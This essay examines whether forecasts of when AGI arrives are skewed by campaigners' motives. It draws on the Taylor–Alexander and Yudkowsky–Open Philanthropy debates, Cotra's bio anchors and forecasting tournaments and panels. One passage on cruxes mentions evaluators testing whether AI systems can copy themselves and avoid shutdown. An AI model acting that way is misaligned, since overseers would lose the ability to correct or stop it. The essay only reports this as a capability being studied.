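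Taylor's historical parallel was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort, begun in 1982, to build AI from large numbers of processors working in parallel. It alarmed the United States, where companies formed a research consortium in response and the Defense Department started its own long-term programme. When the Japanese project wound down in 1992 without reaching its main goals, some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the threat to get government money. In conversations about AI risk, Taylor had heard people reason similarly that careless people would build AGI soon, so careful people had to build it first and discuss their strategy in private. Griffes (2019) picked out this passage when he shared the post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

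According to Taylor, people who expressed doubts faced disapproval. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the AI methods of 1965, his colleagues at MIT avoided being seen at lunch with him. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus repeated his view that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, could not reason. Several researchers told him that this was well known, that he should offer a solution, or that he should submit papers to conferences instead of writing for magazines. Taylor inferred that a critic who must offer a solution ends up giving people another reason to expect AGI soon. A respected person in the field had also discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments at all, in case this sped up AGI.

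She mostly meant motivated reasoning and did not think most of these people were consciously lying, though she also wrote that people were "being duped into believing a lie". She wasn't certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

The Marcus episode is Taylor's weakest evidence. Zachary Lipton, one of the researchers she quoted, answered that she had left out context and that he was more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Yann LeCun, whom she also quoted, was telling audiences that the field was very far from truly intelligent machines. Neither man, then, had short timelines to defend. Taylor replied that their rule about criticism favours short timelines regardless of their own beliefs. That is possible, but a dispute over credit explains the episode just as well, since Marcus was claiming to have made the point first.

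The Japanese parallel is better because the exaggeration in that case brought in money. But it fits campaigners for a slowdown badly, because a rival who is about to succeed is a reason to hurry, and the Americans who exaggerated wanted more AI research.

### Alexander's reply and the question of net bias

The blogger Scott Alexander objected first to the word "scam". He argued that someone who honestly reports the result of unconsciously biased reasoning is not running a scam. He also said Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she had biases like everyone else.

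He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of those Taylor criticised were professors. He also argued that bias in a source does not make the opposite view true. For example, people in some fields, such as religion, are inclined to think AI will never happen, but their bias is not evidence that it will.

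Alexander's main objection was that Taylor had listed pressures in one direction only. Someone might call support for the Democratic Party a scam because people inherit it from their families and see campaign advertisements. The same is true of support for the Republican Party, so one can't tell from these influences which party's supporters are more deceived. Alexander thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines.

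Taylor answered that she couldn't have without lying. Courts hear one side's case at a time, she said, and some cases are stronger than others. She could not prove that the other side had no equally strong case, but discovering new pressures would not remove the ones she had described.

She is right that pressures in one direction are real even if others oppose them. But you have to know the size of both to say whether a forecast date is too early, and her post did not try to measure the opposing pressures. Other commenters suggested what those might be. One said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom feared that hype would cost the field credibility and funding, as it had before. Another pointed out that Alexander's nonprofits also had an interest, because a think tank's advice is worth more if a new technology is dangerous. This was the closest the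 2019 thread came to the charge against today's campaigners.

The forecast Taylor ridiculed, AGI within 20 years of 2019, still looks plausible. Its date of 2039 falls between the Metaculus median and the date in AI Impacts' latest survey. One of the sceptical commenters said six years later that the AI boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI. This makes suspect motives weaker evidence that a forecast's date is wrong.

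### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claims that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it held badly mistaken views, promoted them at the expense of better ones and let them control funding. His main example of their timelines is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, whose median forecast was about thirty years away. He says staff told him that applicants, including his own institute, should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly such views. In the replies, he grants that the people he criticizes were earnest but calls their dates "ultimately self-serving" because, he says, they had failed to notice how much their beliefs followed what pleased funders and friends.

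Cotra's method became known as biological anchors. She was forecasting transformative AI, software that would have at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She took this to mean world economic growth of 20% to 30% a year if people used the software wherever it was profitable. As Alexander describes it in an earlier post, *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation the human brain performs, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that performs as much. The training estimate depends on the biological process used for comparison. The medians ranged from about 10^28 arithmetic operations for her lowest anchor, based on one human lifetime, to 10^41 for her highest, based on the whole evolution of animal brains. She combined the anchors in a weighted average and asked when somebody would be able to afford that much computation.

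With constant growth, the last step is simple:

years to wait = log(R / C) / log(g)

R is the computation required, C is the computation used in today's largest training run, and g is the yearly growth in effective computation, which is growth in physical computation multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. In 2020, C was about 10^23 operations, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks that most of Cotra's assumptions held up and that her forecast failed because it underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. A 2025 review using data from the research group Epoch put the improvement at 200% a year, a tripling of efficiency. If the requirement were, hypothetically, 10^35 operations, roughly halfway between her lowest and highest estimates, and physical computation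 grew 3.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's data, the wait from 2020 would be 18 years at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress and under 12 at Epoch's.

So this mistake moves the date by about six years, which is a large shift but not enough to move it from the early 2030s to the 2050s. Cotra also assumed that the size of the world economy would eventually limit growth in spending, and that algorithms could become only 100 to 100,000 times more efficient in total, depending on the anchor. At Epoch's rate, algorithms would have reached the lower of these limits in little more than four years.

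A wish for a respectable date could explain only part of the error in Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between two and three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. Her rate was about 0.4 doublings of efficiency per year, compared with 0.75 in the study and about 1.6 in Epoch's estimate. Relative to Epoch's figure, about 30% of her error came from her own adjustment, which a motive could have influenced, and 70% from a published result. She also told readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and that many of them would want to change her numbers.

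One of Alexander's readers suspected that if Cotra had got the rate of algorithmic progress right, she would have adjusted another number to keep the date sensible. The reader noted that she later revised her forecast in the same direction as opinion around her, although before ChatGPT came out. Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less, because Cotra had almost no other data to choose from. But she did have other choices in 2020, and when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress.

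Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, changed the inputs he disagreed with in the same spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should trust a method that produces 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, and suggested that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe. A commenter under *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* had run into the same problem when reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He said so in his introduction and wrote mostly about possible pathways.

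### What the defenders said

Yudkowsky asked for counter-evidence that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, someone with a median AGI forecast of under thirty years had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a forecast. He would not count evidence that the organisation had merely tolerated internal dissent.

The most direct answer came from a commenter familiar with the staff, on the LessWrong copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter said that many staff members had median timelines under thirty years, and believed that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, because staff thought their grants could do the most in those scenarios. If this is right, the 2050 median did not determine how the money was spent. But this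 is a recollection, and a review of the grants would be much stronger evidence.

A later Open Philanthropy report by Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI's help with AI research and got a median forecast of 2043. Davidson published it soon after ChatGPT's release, so a cynic could suspect that he waited until early dates were respectable. In another reply, someone who had worked on the engineering said that the basic model existed by December 2021 and that the nearly final report was ready well before ChatGPT.

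Yudkowsky's accusation included effective altruists in Oxford. In reply, someone who had run an exercise in 2017 with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed the median dates for AGI that eight people had given without seeing each other's answers: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median of these is 2034, within a year of the Metaculus median in 2026. This refutes the claim about Oxford, or at least about that institute, but these people did not control Open Philanthropy's grants.

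Some defended the forecast itself. One commenter still thought a median of around 2050 was reasonable for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, and put his own at about 2045. Others recalled that in 2020 many effective altruists expected AI even later, so her report moved them towards earlier dates. The report also predicted training runs costing a billion dollars by 2025, which most outsiders did not expect. Cotra's 2050 will still prove closer than the 2030 Kokotajlo got from her spreadsheet if transformative AI arrives after 2040.

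Yudkowsky's best evidence of a biased process is a contest in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. He says all the money went to people arguing for longer timelines or lower risk, and that he could have predicted this. The organisation announced the winners in 2023, after his own cutoff date for evidence. Even without that problem, one would need to see the losing entries to tell whether the judging was biased, because unbiased judges would have made the same choices if the better essays were on that side.

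### Pressures towards long timelines

Kokotajlo holds that the pressures towards long timelines, such as the wish to look sober, are stronger than those towards short ones. Someone who predicts AGI in five years, rather than thirty, risks sounding like a crank to officials and donors. The field's history adds to this pressure. Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy partly because its staff had encountered the view that people repeatedly over-hype AI, and wanted to know whether to adjust their own timelines to account for it.

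Some testimony indicates that such pressures changed what people said in public. An anonymous commenter under Yudkowsky's post remembered a confidential talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy on AI. The speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and miss that it was dangerous. Taylor had treated secrecy as cover for weak arguments, but in this account it hid short timelines and so made the community's timelines look longer in public than they were. Strategic exaggeration by alarmed people would have the opposite effect, though the evidence here is one person's memory of one event.

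The wish to look sober may affect people's tone more than their beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks effective altruists phrase their warnings about superintelligence mildly to keep them acceptable in polite company. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser replied, speaking for himself, that since 2010 he had held something close to the blunter view that anyone who builds superintelligence under present conditions will probably kill everyone. If so, readers who inferred from mild phrasing that he was less worried misjudged him.

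### Which arguments get found

In a 2023 essay, the forecaster Nuño Sempere explained why he distrusted very high estimates of AI risk, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, though he still considered the risk important. He argued that people had worked for years to find and spread arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. As a result, a newcomer who judged every argument fairly could still end up with a distorted view.

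Finding more of the arguments on one side than on the other can bias even an honest reader by a large amount. Suppose there are ten good, independent arguments on each side, and each should multiply the odds of its conclusion by 1.5, so that together they cancel out. If the community has found eight on one side and three on the other, an honest reader who starts at 50% will multiply the odds by 1.5^5, or about 7.6, and end at 88%. Sempere was writing about risk, but arguments for early AGI could accumulate in the same way in a community that formed out of concern about AI risk.

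One commenter replied that people had argued about AI risk for so long that few new arguments remained to be found. By then, the commenter reasoned, it hardly mattered if one side put in ten times as much effort, though it would have mattered a great deal when only a few arguments had been made. The commenter also thought that effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than most groups do, and that many outsiders had tried to refute those arguments, though less thoroughly.

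Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area tend to raise their estimates of AI risk, and suspected social pressure was the cause. The movers might equally have learned something, since many leading AI researchers work there. It would help to know whether they could name the argument that changed their minds, and whether they returned to their old estimates after moving away.

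### When a motive can explain any forecast

Alexander's objection to Taylor also applies to Yudkowsky, who says Open Philanthropy's staff believed what pleased their friends. In 2016 the organisation disclosed that its closest technical advisers on AI were friends of its leadership. They included Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic and is among the people who expect powerful AI soonest. Yudkowsky attributes Cotra's median of about 2050 to a wish to be respectable, but if it had been 2030, a critic could have blamed those friendships. Yudkowsky does criticise both sides, as he also objected to the title of AI 2027 for sacrificing credibility to get attention.

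Bayes' rule shows how little such explanations add. The odds that a forecaster is biased should change by the ratio of two probabilities, that of seeing the evidence if she is biased and that of seeing it if she isn't. Say a determined critic can find a plausible motive for 95% of biased forecasters and 90% of unbiased ones. The ratio is 1.06, and someone who began at 50% should move to 51%. Now suppose that 40% of biased forecasters, but only 5% of unbiased ones, give a different date in private. Finding such a gap multiplies the odds by eight, and 50% becomes 89%. (All four percentages are invented.)

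An accusation of bias is stronger when the accuser predicts which way the motive would shift a forecast, then checks a case where the forecaster's honest beliefs would not shift it the same way. Yudkowsky's account of the advice to grant applicants suggests one such case. If researchers were telling Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear, their applications should give later dates for AGI than they gave colleagues in the same months. Old applications and emails could settle whether they did.

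Someone who doesn't know which way each choice moves the result could also check a long report like Cotra's by listing her judgement calls and the defensible alternatives. Someone else could then count how many choices made the forecast earlier and how many made it later. If ten independent choices were equally likely to go either way, all ten would agree in about one in 512 reports. One forecaster's choices are never fully independent, because a cautious person's caution affects all of them, so a lopsided count would show a lean but not its cause. The one choice examined closely so far, the rate of algorithmic progress, made the forecast later.

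In 2019, Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying. The survey would have to use the same wording for early and late AGI dates. It could also ask staff at organisations that campaign for a slowdown what would happen at work if they announced a median AGI forecast of 2050.

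## Tournaments and panels that scored forecasters

A fair test of the bias claim would compare forecasts that campaigners and non-campaigners made on identically worded questions before anyone knew the outcomes. The tournaments held so far did not group forecasters by their views on a slowdown, but some asked how dangerous they thought AI was. The Forecasting Research Institute ran most of these. It is a nonprofit whose chief scientist, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the tournaments that first identified superforecasters, people with a top record in such tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Some of the institute's questions about AI now have answers, so one can at least check whether the forecasters more worried about AI overestimated how fast it would progress.

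### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams, giving new forecasts after each debate, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to the same answers, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the groups didn't converge.

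Forecasts about 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay the people who made them, so for distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting closely what other skilled forecasters will say. It also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Reciprocal scoring discourages strategic exaggeration, because a campaigner who moves a date ten years earlier for effect loses money. But it also rewards conformity, because a participant who is sure that the other forecasters' dates are ten years too late still scores best by predicting those dates.

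Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the XPT's forecasts about AGI. One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioning, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The median AI expert said 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100, although only nine AI experts answered. A system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most office jobs, so the conditions are less demanding than AGI.

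Forecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters put it at 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while the five AI experts who answered gave 9% and 46%.

The experts were more worried than the superforecasters. They gave higher estimates on most of the tournament's questions, with the widest gap on AI, and they expected advanced AI fourteen years sooner. Critics see the same correlation between worry and shorter timelines among campaigners, but the tournament's participants earned money for careful forecasts and had no audience to alarm.

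The superforecasters' AGI forecasts were not very stable. In a survey after the tournament, without rewards, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, lower than the 20.5% chance they had given that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The survey defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour or that transform the economy as much as such systems would. But answers within the survey were also inconsistent. About 26% of the superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while about 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years.

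Other forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics gave far earlier dates, so such a record evidently doesn't settle when AGI will arrive. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of AGI at 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, defining it as a system that can pass a Turing test against a very able human judge with access to experts. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and the definitions differ, but neither seems enough to explain the difference between 1% and 31%. 80,000 Hours points out that Samotsvety had studied AI much more deeply and that its members were also more likely to have thought AI important in the first place.

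### Who was closer on the first questions to resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025 in a report that year, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on hard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

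| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the more worried group was less wrong on all four questions. If worry had made the experts' forecasts too early, they should have overestimated progress on some of these questions.

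The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, and the ratios for the other three outcomes are between 2.2 and 3.5. Multiplied together, the four ratios come to about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the outcomes were independent. But improvements in the same kind of model produced all four. If the four amount to one event, the evidence is nearer 3 to 1, which should move someone from even odds to about 75%.

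The climate questions suggest that optimism about their own field may explain the AI experts' success. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields the specialists expected their own technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate in climate technology. AI Impacts' selection argument, that optimists about a technology are the ones who specialise in it, fits both results.

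The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on these short-run questions with their estimates of the long-run risk of catastrophe. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is an imprecise test of the bias claim, although it is often the first one cited on whether worriers forecast badly. The accuracy scores cover questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen as well as AI, and they don't show the direction of errors. A worried participant who expected AI advances too early and a calm one who expected them too late could get identical scores. The institute has the data for a more precise test, which would correlate each participant's estimate of AI risk with their signed error on the AI questions alone.

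In an earlier contest, in 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had professional forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. He ran a follow-up contest in 2022. The forecasters underestimated progress both times, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underestimated it even more. So knowing about AI did not by itself keep people from underestimating its progress. The experts in the 2022 tournament may have done better because many of them worked on AI's dangers and therefore took rapid progress seriously, but a handful of questions in two contests can't establish this.

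### Worry that does not depend on the next few years

Critics say a campaign to slow AI needs an emergency. If they are right, people worried about AI should expect something dramatic soon, and they should worry less when shown a calmer near future. The Forecasting Research Institute examined this in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 and summarises them in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The journal version is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

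Eleven people "concerned" about AI and eleven "sceptics" spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, in writing and on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were domain experts, as were all the concerned participants. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

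The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides disagreed because they had misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. In the institute's example of a useful crux, a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average 25%, as they must if she is consistent.

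The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Many questions about AI capabilities and near-term economic effects were weaker cruxes. Near-term expectations therefore explained little of the disagreement, and the concerned participants would keep most of their worry even if 2030 were uneventful.

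The two groups did disagree about the longer term, mostly over how fast powerful AI would change the world once it exists. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptical group's was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups put similar odds on at least one of a list of very bad outcomes from AI, 40% and 30%. Nobody will be able to score their forecasts about the speed of change for decades.

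Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Campaigners who were trying to keep up the alarm, consciously or not, would be reluctant to treat their campaign's progress as a reason to worry less.

The study is limited as evidence about worried people in general. The effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, referred the concerned participants. The institute also chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so neither represents typical opinion. The study mentions motivated reasoning, citing Kunda's review, as one possible reason why so much discussion changed so little, though this would apply to the sceptics as much as to the concerned.

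Worry in these studies is also distinct from advocacy. One participant on the sceptical side wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason why the policy response should differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. Someone like that could sign a call for a slowdown while expecting AGI to be very far off.

More recent evidence bears on whether expecting rapid progress leads people to worry about AI or the reverse. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They answered first assuming slow progress to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant, and then assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median estimate was 2% in the slow case and 10%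 in the rapid one, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Respondents on both sides of the debate explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Only the assumed speed differed between the two questions, so people who expect rapid progress have a reason to worry more, whether or not worry also influences their timelines.

### The LEAP panel against events

Those 2026 questions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the institute began in 2025. Every month the institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the future of AI, so LEAP should eventually provide a better record of their errors than a single tournament can. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the great majority of the first forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

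Several of those forecasts already look too cautious. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, that was found with the company's model Claude. Williams writes that others have independently verified the proof.

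In late 2025 the panel predicted how well AI would do on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

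A reader objected that the score came from only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Several earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The objection is reasonable, because a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of fifteen about one time in twenty, and developers test many models. But the forecast was about the best published score, whether or not luck contributed to it, and it was four or five years too late.

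The clearest comparison uses METR's time horizon, here at 80% success instead of 50%. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest such horizon by the end of the year, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was already close to all three medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

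The same experts expected AI to handle 8-hour tasks at 80% success in 2030. The best 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of 8 hours. If that horizon doubled only every seven months, the slower of the two speeds that Williams gives for the 50% horizon, it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. The median expert was therefore forecasting a sharp slowdown, though there was no sign of one at the time.

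LEAP also allows a rough check on whether forecasters who dislike AI tend to give early dates. The table combines the panel's answers from April to June 2026. A "major harm" is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

| Group | Expect AI's impact on the US over 20 years to be positive | Chance of a major harm by 2050 | Median year for 8-hour tasks at 80% success |
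|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 70% | 2028 |
| Experts | 57.5% | 62% | 2030 |
| Public | 42.0% | 35% | 2037 |

The public has the most negative overall view of AI and gives the latest date. The superforecasters are the most hopeful and the most inclined to expect a disaster, and they give the earliest date. A general dislike of AI therefore doesn't seem to produce early dates here. A simpler reading is that people who think AI will be powerful expect it to do more good and more harm, and expect both sooner. Three group medians are weak evidence for any of this, and the groups differ in much besides their attitudes.

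The superforecasters' views have changed since 2022, when they gave the latest dates of any group in the tournament. LEAP asked twice, nine months apart, how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. Their most common answer moved from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity. Superforecasters' reputations depend on accuracy and they have no campaign to serve, and they have been moving towards the views of people they used to disagree with.

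Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for 2025. The median forecast was about right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and for RE-Bench, which measures research engineering. It was fairly close on two other tests and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which covers cybersecurity. Some of those who missed on Cybench had reasoned that the test was hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. It seems that people can forecast AI well a year ahead when they follow the trend, and that they make large errors over longer periods or when they assume the trend will change.

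### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the widest comparison so far, scoring superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself on their forecasts for the previous eighteen months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

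Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more bullish than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for 2026 was 62 percentage points too low, but that exaggerates the error, because scores climb steeply in the middle of a benchmark's range and a delay of a few months there lowers the score by dozens of points. Measured in time, he was more than three years too late on a forecast that looked about five years ahead. That is still a large error, and the less bullish panelists were off by even more.

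Todd did better on the 80% time horizon, where he expected 6 hours by the end of 2026 and thinks this is on track. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. But Todd thinks his own revenue forecast for the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

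Revenue is the most useful of these measures because a company can't train a model to score well on it as it can on a benchmark. But revenue measures what customers will pay, which may exceed what AI can do for them if they are buying in the hope that it will prove useful. Todd agrees with most forecasters that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and neither he nor they expected large effects by now.

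Todd blames two mistakes for his slow forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, so he often chose a number halfway between. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when on a steady exponential it takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake comes from wanting AI progress to be fast or slow, and both make forecast dates too late. Most of the panel could presumably have made the same mistakes.

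He has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress vindicates him. He also chose which forecasts to display, and eighteen months in which AI stayed on its fastest trend would make any bullish forecaster look good. However, he reports his own failures in detail, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Forecasts for the same benchmarks in LEAP's own publications show the same pattern, so the main finding doesn't depend on his account alone.

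Todd's verdict on company leaders deserves some caution, because a small error on near-term products is compatible with a large one on AGI. He suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, it was wise to expect it in six to eighteen, and he calls this only a little too optimistic. That is fair over six months, but in January 2025 these leaders were predicting AGI within two to five years. If the same ratio held, the wait could be as long as six to fifteen years, and the latest date would be 2040.

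The leaders, who had an incentive to impress investors, were the only group in the comparison whose errors mostly ran in the direction that critics attribute to campaigners. Todd did not score campaigners for a slowdown as a group, and nobody else has done so on a common set of questions. The closest thing is the AI 2027 team's grading of its own scenario, which put real progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

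### Forecasts that still point to later dates

The experts underestimated progress on benchmarks for several years, but they still do not think AGI is close. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about a commercially available system that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

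The experts' date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, though people often quote it without that condition. The experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about half of that, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different people. The experts' definition of AGI is also stricter than this report's, since it requires a system to beat the top tenth of professionals in every field the definition covers. A forecaster could expect AI to do most cognitive work as well as ordinary people in 2035 and still answer 2050.

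The question is also unusual because it resolves by what the panel will believe, and half of a large group of experts may not agree that AGI exists until years after it does. Questions of this type are also easy to misread. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in the framing of a question that asked for predictions about the panel's future opinion, and the institute revised its report.

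Different assumptions about policy make it even harder to compare these forecasts with those of campaigners. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some teams in the 2022 tournament gave deliberate slowdowns as one reason for their late dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which explains part of any gap between its dates and the others.

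The panel's poor record on benchmarks is a reason to move its 2050 date for AGI earlier, because the same people expected a slowdown in METR's trend that had not begun. But AGI requires much that these tests leave out, such as long projects with unclear goals, and Naam's data from OpenAI and Google suggest that models do far worse on real work than benchmark trends imply. Being three years late on FrontierMath therefore doesn't show how late a forecaster is on AGI, or whether they are late at all.

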